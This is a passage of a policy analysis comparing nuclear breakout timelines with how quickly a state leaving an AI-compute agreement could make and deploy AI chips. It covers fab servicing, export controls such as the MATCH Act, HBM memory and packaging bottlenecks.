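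The fabs would matter much sooner if the agreement had locked or removed the installed chips, or if another country destroyed them. They would also matter if the state were trying to keep up with a rival. If the United States had 72 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it had about 14 million, so China would be far behind even if it seized every chip in its territory.

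Some countries have many fabs but few AI chips. The United States and China together have received about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries, including Taiwan and South Korea. After a withdrawal, Taiwan and South Korea could make many new chips but would have comparatively few existing ones to seize.

### How plutonium and chips age

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. During Yongbyon's eight-year freeze, 25 kilograms of it would have lost about 6 grams to decay. The rods containing it were less durable because their magnesium-alloy cladding corrodes in water, so the American and North Korean teams sealed them in canisters.

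Chips last for years at most, whereas stored nuclear material can last for millennia. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years, but that the exact figure is controversial. If 5 to 10 per cent of the working chips in a stock failed each year and nobody replaced them, 43 to 66 per cent would be left after eight years. Chips that inspectors kept switched off should last longer, since heat and current cause much of the wear.

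Chips also fall behind newer ones, but how much this matters depends on the agreement. If other countries keep buying chips at the present rate, a stock that is 10 per cent of the world's total today will be about 4 per cent in a year. If everyone stops buying, the stock will keep its share.

Better algorithms can offset chip failures. A stock that lost 10 per cent of its chips annually would shrink to 73 per cent over three years, but at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, each remaining chip could do the work of 27. The stock could then do about 20 times as much work as when inspectors first locked it. A treaty that restricted AI research would slow this progress, but algorithms would need to improve by only about 11 per cent a year to make up for the failures.

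This calculation may overstate what old chips can do, because new algorithms may need more memory or faster connections than those chips have. It also considers only the resources needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If a rival with newer chips has the same algorithms, the state with the old stock does not narrow the gap.

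## Foreign servicing, spare parts and consumables

A fab that switches to AI chips has to run for months before the first of those chips come out. During that time its machine parts wear out and its chemicals run low, and foreign companies supply many of the replacements. If the switch breaks an agreement, those companies' governments may forbid them to help.

Losing foreign servicing, spare parts and consumables would reduce a fab's output gradually, but experts disagree about how quickly. The question has become a practical one in 2026 because the US Congress is considering a bill to restrict servicing of the lithography machines that print China's most advanced chips.

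### What a fab uses up

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate chipmaking machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. Lithography machines also need software updates, and Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* notes that ASML holds the tools and proprietary knowledge for servicing its own. An expert cited by CNAS (2025) says ASML needs to maintain its machines about every six months. Presumably on-site engineers handle everyday faults and ASML's specialists come in for larger jobs.

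Many parts wear out in normal use. The plasma in an etching machine eats away the rings around the wafer, and the laser that supplies light to a deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine eventually has to be replaced. The usual suppliers of these lasers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan.

A fab also uses up materials every day, such as photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that records the circuit pattern on the wafer. A 7-nanometre wafer needs a fresh coat for every exposure. The storage times in the table are industry rules of thumb and vary by product.

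| Input | Main suppliers | How long a stock keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Toolmakers and local subcontractors | No stock possible, but a state can hire them |
| Metal, ceramic and quartz parts | Toolmakers and their suppliers | Many years |
| Rubber seals | Firms in several countries | Several years |
| Photoresist | A few Japanese companies | 6 to 12 months, chilled |
| Neon and other inert gases | Several countries, including China | Indefinitely |
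| Blank wafers | Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea; some Chinese firms | A year or more |
| Masks | The fab itself or specialist mask makers | Years, with cleaning |
| Software | Toolmakers | Indefinitely, but without updates |

Photoresist is the hardest of these to stockpile because it keeps for only 6 to 12 months, which at SMIC's pace is roughly one production cycle. If a state bought two years' supply, much of it would expire before the fab could use it. Chinese companies make some photoresist for DUV machines, but much less than the country uses.

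Chipmakers have had two recent interruptions to their materials without a major stoppage. In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea, and in 2022 the Russian invasion shut down the Ukrainian companies that had supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Fabs drew on their stocks and found other suppliers. But both interruptions were much milder than a full embargo would be, because Japan kept granting licences and other countries could make neon.

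Machines and their parts give foreign governments more leverage than gases do. McGuire reports that five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. They hold the whole market for the most advanced lithography, etching, deposition and inspection machines.

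### What the nuclear sites needed from abroad

North Korea mined its own uranium, and the Yongbyon reactor burned it without enrichment. The reactor's graphite stays in place for years, and its coolant, carbon dioxide, is easy to make. An ordinary machine shop could make parts precise enough for the reactor. Other countries could punish North Korea for restarting the reactor, but they could withhold little that the reactor needed to run. The suspension of oil shipments in November 2002, for example, hurt the North Korean economy without slowing the restart.

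Iran depended more on imports. Its centrifuges needed high-strength steel, carbon fibre, bearings and vacuum equipment, and it bought much of this abroad, often through front companies. These materials keep for years, so Iran could buy them whenever it found a seller and use them later.

The 2015 deal left Iran with a large stock of spare centrifuges. Iran removed about 13,000 surplus machines and stored them under IAEA seal, and it could use them to replace installed ones that broke. About 6,000 remained installed, so each had roughly two spares. A broken centrifuge also does little harm to the rest of the plant, because the others can keep enriching while staff replace it.

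Both countries needed outside help mainly to build their plants, whereas a fab needs it every week. A few months without suppliers would hardly affect a reactor with a full load of fuel, but would leave a fab short of photoresist.

### Chinese chipmakers that lost American support

On 29 October 2018, the US Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory-chip maker, on the Entity List, an export blacklist. Jinhua was preparing for mass production at a new plant costing more than $5 billion, and its American rival Micron had accused it of stealing trade secrets. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days, and UMC, the Taiwanese company developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, suspended that work.

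Press reports in January 2019 said Jinhua would stop production that March. It had planned to process about 60,000 wafers a month, but for years it sold almost nothing, and McGuire says it nearly went out of business. A US judge acquitted the company of economic espionage in February 2024. By the end of that year, the trade press reported that it was selling older kinds of memory at low prices, so a partial recovery took about six years.

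Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory in Wuhan, did much better. On 7 October 2022 the United States announced rules that barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs. Within a week, KLA and Lam Research had reportedly pulled their staff out of YMTC and stopped installing new machines. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in December. Early in 2023, the press reported that YMTC was laying off about a tenth of its workforce, cutting equipment orders and delaying a second plant.

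However, YMTC's existing lines kept running. The company did not publish its output, so outsiders cannot tell how many wafers it lost. Most of the damage seems to have been to its growth. Press estimates put its capacity at around 100,000 wafers a month before the rules and around 130,000 by 2025, and by then it was selling more advanced memory than in 2022.

The main difference between the two companies is that YMTC already had a working process and staff who knew how to run it, while Jinhua needed foreign engineers to start production. If a state left a chip agreement, YMTC would be the better guide to what would happen to its running fabs, and Jinhua to fabs still installing machines or developing a process.

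YMTC is still an imperfect guide, because other foreign suppliers, including ASML and Tokyo Electron, stayed and could keep supporting Chinese fabs after the American companies left. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that non-American toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese firms as US controls tightened. McGuire says ASML and Tokyo Electron's revenue from such firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. Flash memory also depends less on the finest lithography than processors do, and more on etching and deposition. ChinaTalk judges Chinese toolmakers in those two areas to be at or near the level that advanced chips require.

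McGuire reports that American companies stopped all maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs, both on site and online. SMIC South, which makes processors and has China's largest 7-nanometre line, nevertheless kept running, expanded and improved its yields. SMIC has therefore kept its American machines working for about four years without official help. McGuire gives much of the credit to companies in allied countries that continued to sell and service other equipment, most importantly ASML's lithography machines.

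### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would close this gap. It mainly targets immersion lithography, in which a DUV machine projects the circuit pattern through a thin layer of water to print finer features. SMIC relies on immersion machines because ASML has never shipped its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China.

*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the House sponsor's office, describes a bill that would ban sales of immersion machines to anywhere in China. It would also restrict exports, servicing and technical support to every fab run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT. As first introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill called for allied governments to require licences for servicing at these fabs and to deny those licences.

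Allies would have 150 days to match the American rules. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, on the grounds that the machines contain or depend on American technology. Predictions that China is about to lose ASML's help have been wrong before. In *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, van Gerven (2024) relayed a report that the Netherlands would let ASML's servicing and spare-parts licences lapse at the end of 2024. But the Dutch government still allowed servicing and repair in China in April 2026, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026).

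The bill's restrictions on servicing have weakened since it was introduced on 2 April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that a revision of 16 April eased the pressure on ASML's maintenance contracts. According to BillTrack50, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to add the bill and two other export bills to the annual defence act.

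Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal also reports that negotiators had replaced the outright ban on servicing with a requirement for US permission.

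The MATCH Act was still not law on 5 December 2026, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century. If it became law before the end of the year, the 150 days would end in about May 2027. Its effect on servicing would then depend on how often the Commerce Department granted permission. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce only as much as it must.

The Dutch government objects to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson calls such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. But the argument is reasonable, because Chinese fabs have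 little reason to buy inferior local machines while they can get ASML's.

### Would the machines stop within a year?

Some experts told ChinaTalk that without foreign servicing, all of these machines would be inoperable within a year. CNAS claims only that a cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's immersion machines in that time. McGuire says in one passage that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, and in another that its production would degrade. The difference matters because a fab that lost a third of its capacity would be significantly degraded but could still make a lot of AI chips.

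The six-month maintenance interval also suggests a gradual decline. If ASML's visits were spread evenly, about a sixth of the machines would be due for maintenance each month, and even those due first would usually keep running for some time after a missed visit.

China would also keep many of the engineers who service the equipment, and the fabs could hire them after their employers left. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers for China locally, and that subcontractors are common. The specialists ASML sends from abroad for particular jobs would be harder to replace.

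Chinese fabs already have some practice in working on foreign tools without the manufacturer's help. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that fabs were using second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines, well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, these engineers include former lithography specialists, and ASML's staff take no part. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* describes the work as preparation for the kind of servicing ban in the MATCH Act.

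Parts are a bigger problem. ChinaTalk notes that unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry and that a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might replace Cymer and Gigaphoton as a laser supplier. But nobody seems to know which parts would run out first. Lenses are probably among the hardest to copy, but they fail much less often than lasers.

China could also take parts from machines it has in reserve. McGuire reports that China bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a figure of 95 DUV machines imported in 2025, which may include simpler types.

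China's advanced lines need only a small share of its immersion machines. ASML rates its recent immersion machines at around 300 wafers an hour. If one averaged half that speed and each 7-nanometre wafer needed 40 immersion exposures, it could support about 2,700 wafers a month. China would then need about 8 machines for 20,000 wafers a month and about 17 for 45,000, the low and high estimates of its advanced capacity in 2025 and early 2026. Both assumptions are rough, but three times as many machines would still be fewer than China bought in 2024. Most of its immersion machines must be making older kinds of chips, and a government could strip those lines to keep the AI lines running.

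New Chinese machines would help much less in the first year or two. TrendForce reports a target of about five domestic immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that many of their critical components still come from Japan, and that delays there have capped the 2026 figure. The cut-off that stopped ASML's servicing might therefore also stop these machines. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports the bank UBS's forecast that China will make immersion machines in volume within two to five years. That would be too late for a sudden breakout today, but it might be soon enough to weaken the threat of a cut-off during a long agreement.

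The evidence from SMIC and from the repair of older machines makes a complete stop within a year unlikely. A serious decline is more plausible, particularly if Japan and the United States also blocked lasers and other parts. Nobody has yet withdrawn ASML's support from a whole country, so the rate of decline is largely guesswork.

### A decline rather than a stop

A simple formula shows how much the rate matters. Let a(t) be the share of machines still working t months after support ends. If a constant fraction of the remaining machines fails each month and nobody repairs them, then

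a(t) = e^(−kt)

where k is the failure rate per month. At k = 0.02, about 2 per cent of the remaining machines fail each month, which might describe a country with good engineers and plenty of parts. At k = 0.10, nearly 10 per cent fail. The table applies both rates to a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month on the day support ends and assumes that output falls in step with the number of working machines.

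| Months after support ends | Wafers a month, slow decay (k = 0.02) | Wafers a month, fast decay (k = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 9,400 | 7,400 |
| 6 | 8,900 | 5,500 |
| 12 | 7,900 | 3,000 |
| 24 | 6,200 | 900 |

Over the first year, the fab would process about 107,000 wafers with slow decay and 70,000 with fast decay, compared with 120,000 if nothing failed. The lost output is modest at first but very large by the second year. Cutting off support therefore works well against a long build-up but poorly against a quick breakout that needs only a few months' production.

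The claim that machines would be inoperable within a year implies faster decay than either column shows. For 95 per cent of them to fail in that time, k would have to be about 0.25. Even then, a line already making AI chips would produce about 38,000 wafers in the first year. At the yields calculated earlier for Huawei's Ascend 950, 160,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 12,800 wafers.

A phone-chip line would be much more vulnerable to a cut-off, because at SMIC's pace its first AI wafers would take eight months to finish, leaving more time for machines to fail. By then only 14 per cent of its machines would be working, and it would finish about 5,400 AI wafers before the rest failed. With fast decay, 45 per cent would still be working after eight months, and with slow decay, 85 per cent.

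Stored parts would delay the decline. In the formula, machines start failing permanently on the first day, but a fab with six months of spares could run at nearly full rate until they ran out. If fast decay began only then, 55 per cent of its machines would still be working after a year, compared with 30 per cent without the spares. A state planning to withdraw could buy extra parts beforehand, and inspectors might find this hard to distinguish from ordinary caution about supplies.

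Moving machines from other lines could delay the decline further. Suppose a country has 100 suitable immersion machines and its AI lines need 17. Even with fast decay, 30 would be working after a year, and the number would not drop below 17 for almost 18 months. In the process, the country would lose most of its other advanced chips and many of the older ones used in cars and appliances. Moving a lithography machine also takes weeks or months of careful work, and some older models may not be accurate enough for 7-nanometre chips.

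In other ways the formula is too optimistic. Every wafer must pass through many kinds of machine, so the scarcest kind limits the whole fab. If all the machines for one essential step failed, production would stop even if 90 per cent of the others were working. Machines can also get worse without failing. Tom's Hardware explains that the main difficulty in upgrading older DUV machines is overlay, the accuracy with which each layer lines up with those below. SMIC's repeated patterning leaves little room for error, so poor maintenance might first show up as fewer working dies per wafer.

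### Which state withdraws

This dependence on foreign support matters most for China, because its suppliers' governments are its rivals. They would probably try to cut off support soon after China withdrew from an agreement. But years of export controls have given Chinese fabs time to prepare by storing machines and finding independent engineers. If the United States refused permission for servicing under the MATCH Act before any AI agreement existed, it would also have less to threaten later, because a fab that had already survived without ASML's support would have none to lose when China withdrew.

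Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, by contrast, have good relations with the toolmakers and have had little reason to prepare for losing their support. TSMC's most advanced lines also use EUV machines, which are much more complicated than DUV machines. If support stopped, these lines might well decline faster than SMIC's. In 2024 ASML reportedly told officials that it could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and it could presumably do the same if Taiwan broke an agreement.

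But cutting off Taiwan would badly hurt the suppliers' own countries, because stopping TSMC's fabs would deprive American and European companies of advanced chips for phones, servers and much else. The threat is technically stronger against an ally than against China, but much harder to carry out.

The United States has three of the five big toolmakers, but its fabs also need ASML's lithography machines and Japanese photoresist. If the United States withdrew from an agreement, the Netherlands and Japan could refuse to supply these. They would be taking a large risk, because the United States could retaliate. McGuire notes that advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain components that only American companies make. The outcome would probably depend more on politics than on which side had more spare parts.

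China has some leverage over the toolmakers too. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for exports of several rare earths, a group of metals used in lasers and other precision equipment. ASML's finance chief said the company had enough materials for the next couple of months, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. A long embargo could therefore limit ASML's ability to supply fabs anywhere, although it would do little to restore servicing in China.

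A cut-off also works much better if all suppliers take part. When American companies left China's advanced fabs, ASML and Tokyo Electron gained business. ChinaTalk describes an earlier failure. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by committing supplier countries in advance to stop servicing any member that broke it. North Korea faced no comparable threat at Yongbyon, because no foreign company serviced the reactor.

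## Turning finished wafers into usable compute

A finished wafer holds dozens of AI processors, but none can be used until they have memory, servers and a data centre. Some of the remaining stages take only weeks, but a shortage at any stage limits how much compute a state gets from its fabs.

### From the wafer to a training run

The fab or a packaging company tests each die with fine probes, then cuts up the wafer. Epoch AI explains that packaging then places the processor dies and high-bandwidth memory side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon full of copper wiring. An ordinary circuit board can't fit the thousands of connections between the dies and the memory. The packaging company bonds the parts to the interposer, mounts it on a base that plugs into a board, and tests the result.

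Server makers then mount the chips on boards and build them into servers, often eight to a server, along with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Technicians install the servers in racks and connect them with switches and cables. Unconnected servers are of little use for a large training run, which divides its work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

The times in the table are rules of thumb, except those for memory, packaging and installation, which come from Epoch AI.

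| Stage | Main suppliers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and cutting wafers | Fabs and packaging companies | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Making HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 5 months from blank memory wafer to finished AI chip |
| Advanced packaging and final tests | TSMC; in China, Tongfu, JCET and Huatian | About 8 weeks |
| Boards, servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron; in China, Huawei and Inspur | 2 to 6 weeks |
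| Networking | NVIDIA, Broadcom; in China, Huawei | Alongside the servers |
| Installation in a ready data centre | Cloud and AI companies | Weeks to 3 months |
| Building a new data centre | Cloud companies and builders | 1 to 3 years |

JP Morgan's estimate of eight months for an Ascend made at SMIC, cited by Tom's Hardware, already includes packaging. Only the server and data-centre work would add to that, and it might take one to four months for the first large batch.

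The figures for TSMC are harder to reconcile. JP Morgan's figure is about three months from blank wafer to packaged chip, but Epoch AI assumes the processor dies are made about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before it ships. Epoch AI's figure may include time finished dies spend waiting for memory or a place on the packaging line.

Memory and processors are made in parallel. If a state started both kinds of wafer on the day it withdrew, the memory would be ready after about five months, well before SMIC's first processors. Memory would therefore not delay the first chip if the state already had the equipment to make HBM, but the state might not have enough memory for later chips.

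### The scarcest part sets the output

An AI chip needs all its parts at once. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) points out that spare wafers or memory produce no extra chips when packaging capacity is short. As a formula:

finished chips per month = min(sets of good dies, sets of memory, packaging slots)

A set is the dies and memory needed to make one chip. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, a set is two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. A packaging slot is the capacity to assemble one chip.

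For example, in September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that China's advanced fabs could supply dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 417,000 a month. But they expected the memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM that year, enough for 250,000 chips, or about 21,000 a month. The table's packaging figure of 67,000 slots a month is an assumption, set equal to Huawei's average monthly shipments in 2025.

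| Case | Dies for | Memory for | Packaging for | Chips a month | Time to make 160,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026 | 417,000 | 21,000 | 67,000 | 21,000 | 9.7 months |
| Twice the wafers | 833,000 | 21,000 | 67,000 | 21,000 | 9.7 months |
| Twice the memory | 417,000 | 42,000 | 67,000 | 42,000 | 4.9 months |
| Four times the memory | 417,000 | 83,000 | 67,000 | 67,000 | 3.0 months |

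Because memory limits output, doubling the wafers only produces more unused dies. Doubling the memory doubles the output, but with four times the memory, packaging becomes the limit.

A state would need about 203,000 of these chips to get 160,000 H100-equivalents. Once its converted fabs were delivering wafers, it would have enough dies in two weeks but would wait almost ten months for the memory. Packaging failures would lengthen the wait, since each one wastes eight good memory stacks and two good dies. At the 80 per cent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, output would fall to 17,000 chips a month and the wait would grow to about a year.

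The forecast of 5 million chips depends on a high estimate of SMIC's capacity. But even 20,000 wafers a month, the low estimate, would supply dies for about 140,000 910Cs, nearly seven times as many as the memory would support. Diverting more wafers from phone chips would make little difference in this example, although the government might do it anyway if it expected more memory later.

### Huawei's memory supply

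Huawei has relied mainly on foreign HBM. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. By then, according to Patel and colleagues, Chinese buyers had acquired 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline.

Any state planning to leave an agreement could build a similar stockpile. HBM keeps for years, and China's 13 million stacks would fit into roughly a cubic metre. But the stockpile was small compared with what TSMC, the world's largest producer, uses. A TSMC vice-president said the company used about 10 million HBM chips every quarter, according to a news report posted on SemiWiki. If he meant stacks, China's stockpile would have lasted TSMC about four months.

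Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei began 2026 with enough for several hundred thousand more 910Cs, partly because smuggled memory had reduced how much of its stockpile it used in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. Its forecast of 1.5 million Ascend chips for the year breaks down as follows.

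| Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, with lower bandwidth | 750,000 Ascend 950PRs |
| Foreign HBM from the store, including what smuggling saved in 2025 | 430,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 Ascend 950DTs |

About two thirds of the chips with HBM depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but stockpiled memory accounts for most of the foreign share.

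The forecast for Chinese HBM may be too high. Each 950DT has four stacks, so 240,000 of them need almost a million stacks, plus replacements for any Huawei loses in packaging. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not ordered mass production. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) says that by late October the company was preparing limited production of HBM3E. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3.

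A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). Huawei was nevertheless shipping memory under its own name. Tom's Hardware says Huawei developed the memory with CXMT, but TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) notes that Huawei has not disclosed where or how it is made. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of it could still be made if foreign supplies were cut off.

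Huawei's dealings with customers also suggest a severe shortage. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may legally sell to China. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find the memory themselves. The report relies on anonymous sources, but it is consistent with the price of the 950DT, which TrendForce says rose by 20 to 50 per cent within two months.

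The shortage should ease within a few years. Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. If CXMT also raised its yield from 25 to 50 per cent, each wafer would supply twice as many stacks. Huawei is also designing its own memory. In *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, the journalist 王 (2026) describes a five-layer memory with twice as many data connections as standard HBM4, which Huawei will present in February 2027. It is unclear how this design relates to the memory planned for Ascend chips.

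Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make chips equal to about 1 million H100s a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That would be only about 1 per cent of NVIDIA's output, but more than six times the 160,000 H100-equivalents in the example. An agreement that relied on China's lack of HBM would therefore need to limit HBM production as well.

Huawei can also avoid HBM, as it apparently does in half of its 2026 chips. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT, so it also counts as about half an H100, but its memory supplies 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. On paper, 750,000 of them equal about 380,000 H100s.

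That figure overstates their usefulness for a large training run. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage at which a model reads a prompt, and the 950DT for training and generating answers. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for modern reinforcement learning on leading models. A determined government might still train on 950PRs, but the processors would spend more time waiting for data. How much this slowed training would depend on the model and the software.

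### Packaging in China

Analysts disagree about whether packaging or memory would limit China first. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and US controls do not explicitly cover many of the machines used for advanced bonding. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) cites a Chinese securities report from March 2026 that instead concluded that packaging and testing would set the upper limit on computing power.

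The two limits overlap, because making HBM involves a lot of packaging. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's memory dies. If the same companies must also join finished memory to Huawei's processors, they may have to split their engineers and machines between the two jobs. But Huawei's search for foreign HBM suggests that memory is the tighter limit now.

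Tongfu's technology comes partly from AMD, the American chip designer. In 2016 AMD sold Tongfu an 85 per cent stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million. A Chinese state fund provided roughly three quarters of the money. AMD also granted the plants a permanent, royalty-free licence to use its packaging technology for any customer. The licence stays in force even if AMD sells its remaining share, so Washington could not end it just by ordering AMD to sell.

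How much the licence helps Huawei is uncertain. A 2016 filing lists HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important Tongfu customer. But Wilcox found no public filing that shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for anyone other than AMD, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips. The licence also covers only the basic processes on which advanced packaging builds. AMD itself uses TSMC to package its MI300X AI chip. Tongfu's years of practice at these plants are probably worth more to China than the legal permission, because a government that had just broken a treaty could ignore licensing rules.

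A state without enough packaging capacity would need time to expand it. TSMC's customers now require new packaging products to go from nothing to peak production in three quarters, according to the SemiWiki report, and yields have to exceed 90 per cent. TSMC has made AI packages for years, so a less experienced company would probably take longer. If the expansion started on the day of withdrawal, though, much of that time would overlap with SMIC's eight-month production cycle.

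### What a state already has when it withdraws

Data centres would delay a large state less than memory would. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of roughly 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 160,000 would need about 160 megawatts. Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, so the total might be nearer 300 megawatts. Chinese companies owned 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which implies at least 1,100 megawatts of suitable power and cooling, though some of it is abroad.

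A state can therefore replace the older chips in its data centres without building anything. On the same electricity, NVIDIA's H100 can do about 1.8 times as much work as the A100 it replaced. But the state loses the work the older chips were doing, so the gain is smaller than the number of new chips suggests. IFP reports that NVIDIA's six-year-old chips were sold out in the cloud and that Google's eight-year-old ones were fully used. Replacement works best if the old chips have worn out or if inspectors have locked or removed them.

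Some older buildings can't cool a modern rack, because companies now pack far more chips into each rack. Engineers can install liquid cooling or spread the servers over more racks. Even a state without a suitable data centre may be able to prepare one while its wafers are in production. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to fill a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 NVIDIA chips and start using them, although it had NVIDIA's help and well-tested equipment.

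China already assembles servers in large numbers, but their networks may depend on foreign fabs. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has had switch chips and server processors made at TSMC through shell companies, and that it is stockpiling networking equipment. If this supply were cut off, SMIC would have to make these chips once the stockpile ran out, using wafers that would otherwise go to Ascend production. The lost wafers would matter little while memory supply limited Ascend production.

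Connecting the servers is a big job. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, so 203,000 chips would fill almost 530 of them. Its new SuperPoD is designed to join 8,192 chips. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had trouble manufacturing racks of only 72 chips, and that building a system a hundred times larger will be harder.

The chips also need working software. Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese AI company DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips. DeepSeek now reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but mainly to run models rather than train them.

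Other countries would run short of different things. South Korea has two of the three main HBM makers as well as advanced fabs. Taiwan has most of the world's advanced packaging. The United States would probably run short of packaging first, since TSMC still sends its Arizona-made Blackwell dies to Taiwan for that step. Intel's US packaging plants could take some of this work but would need time to adapt to another company's chips.

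The products an agreement permits also matter. A state that had made only phone chips could have a first-class fab but little HBM or advanced packaging capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that HBM and advanced packaging have so few suppliers that inspectors could track all new AI chips or, if tracking failed, halt production. That is a good reason to monitor memory and packaging plants as closely as fabs. If the state withdrew from the agreement, inspectors could no longer halt production there, but suppliers elsewhere could still withhold HBM.

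### The work between plutonium and a bomb

Plutonium also needs more work after reprocessing, which nuclear breakout time does not include. So comparing Yongbyon's 12 to 14 weeks for its first 8 kilograms with the eight months or more for an Ascend makes the nuclear route look faster than it was.

To finish a bomb, a state has to turn the plutonium into metal, shape it and fit it into a working device. The IAEA assumes that turning separated plutonium into finished metal parts takes one to three weeks. Building the rest of the device can take much longer if the state starts from nothing, but the state can do most of that work in advance, without any plutonium. Chip designers can likewise finish designing a processor before a fab is available to make it.

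General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could make the material for a bomb in less than two weeks, but would need several more months to make the weapon. If "several months" means three to six, and North Korea needed the same time, its first weapon would have come roughly six to nine months after the letter of December 2002. That is much closer to the time SMIC needs to make a packaged Ascend.

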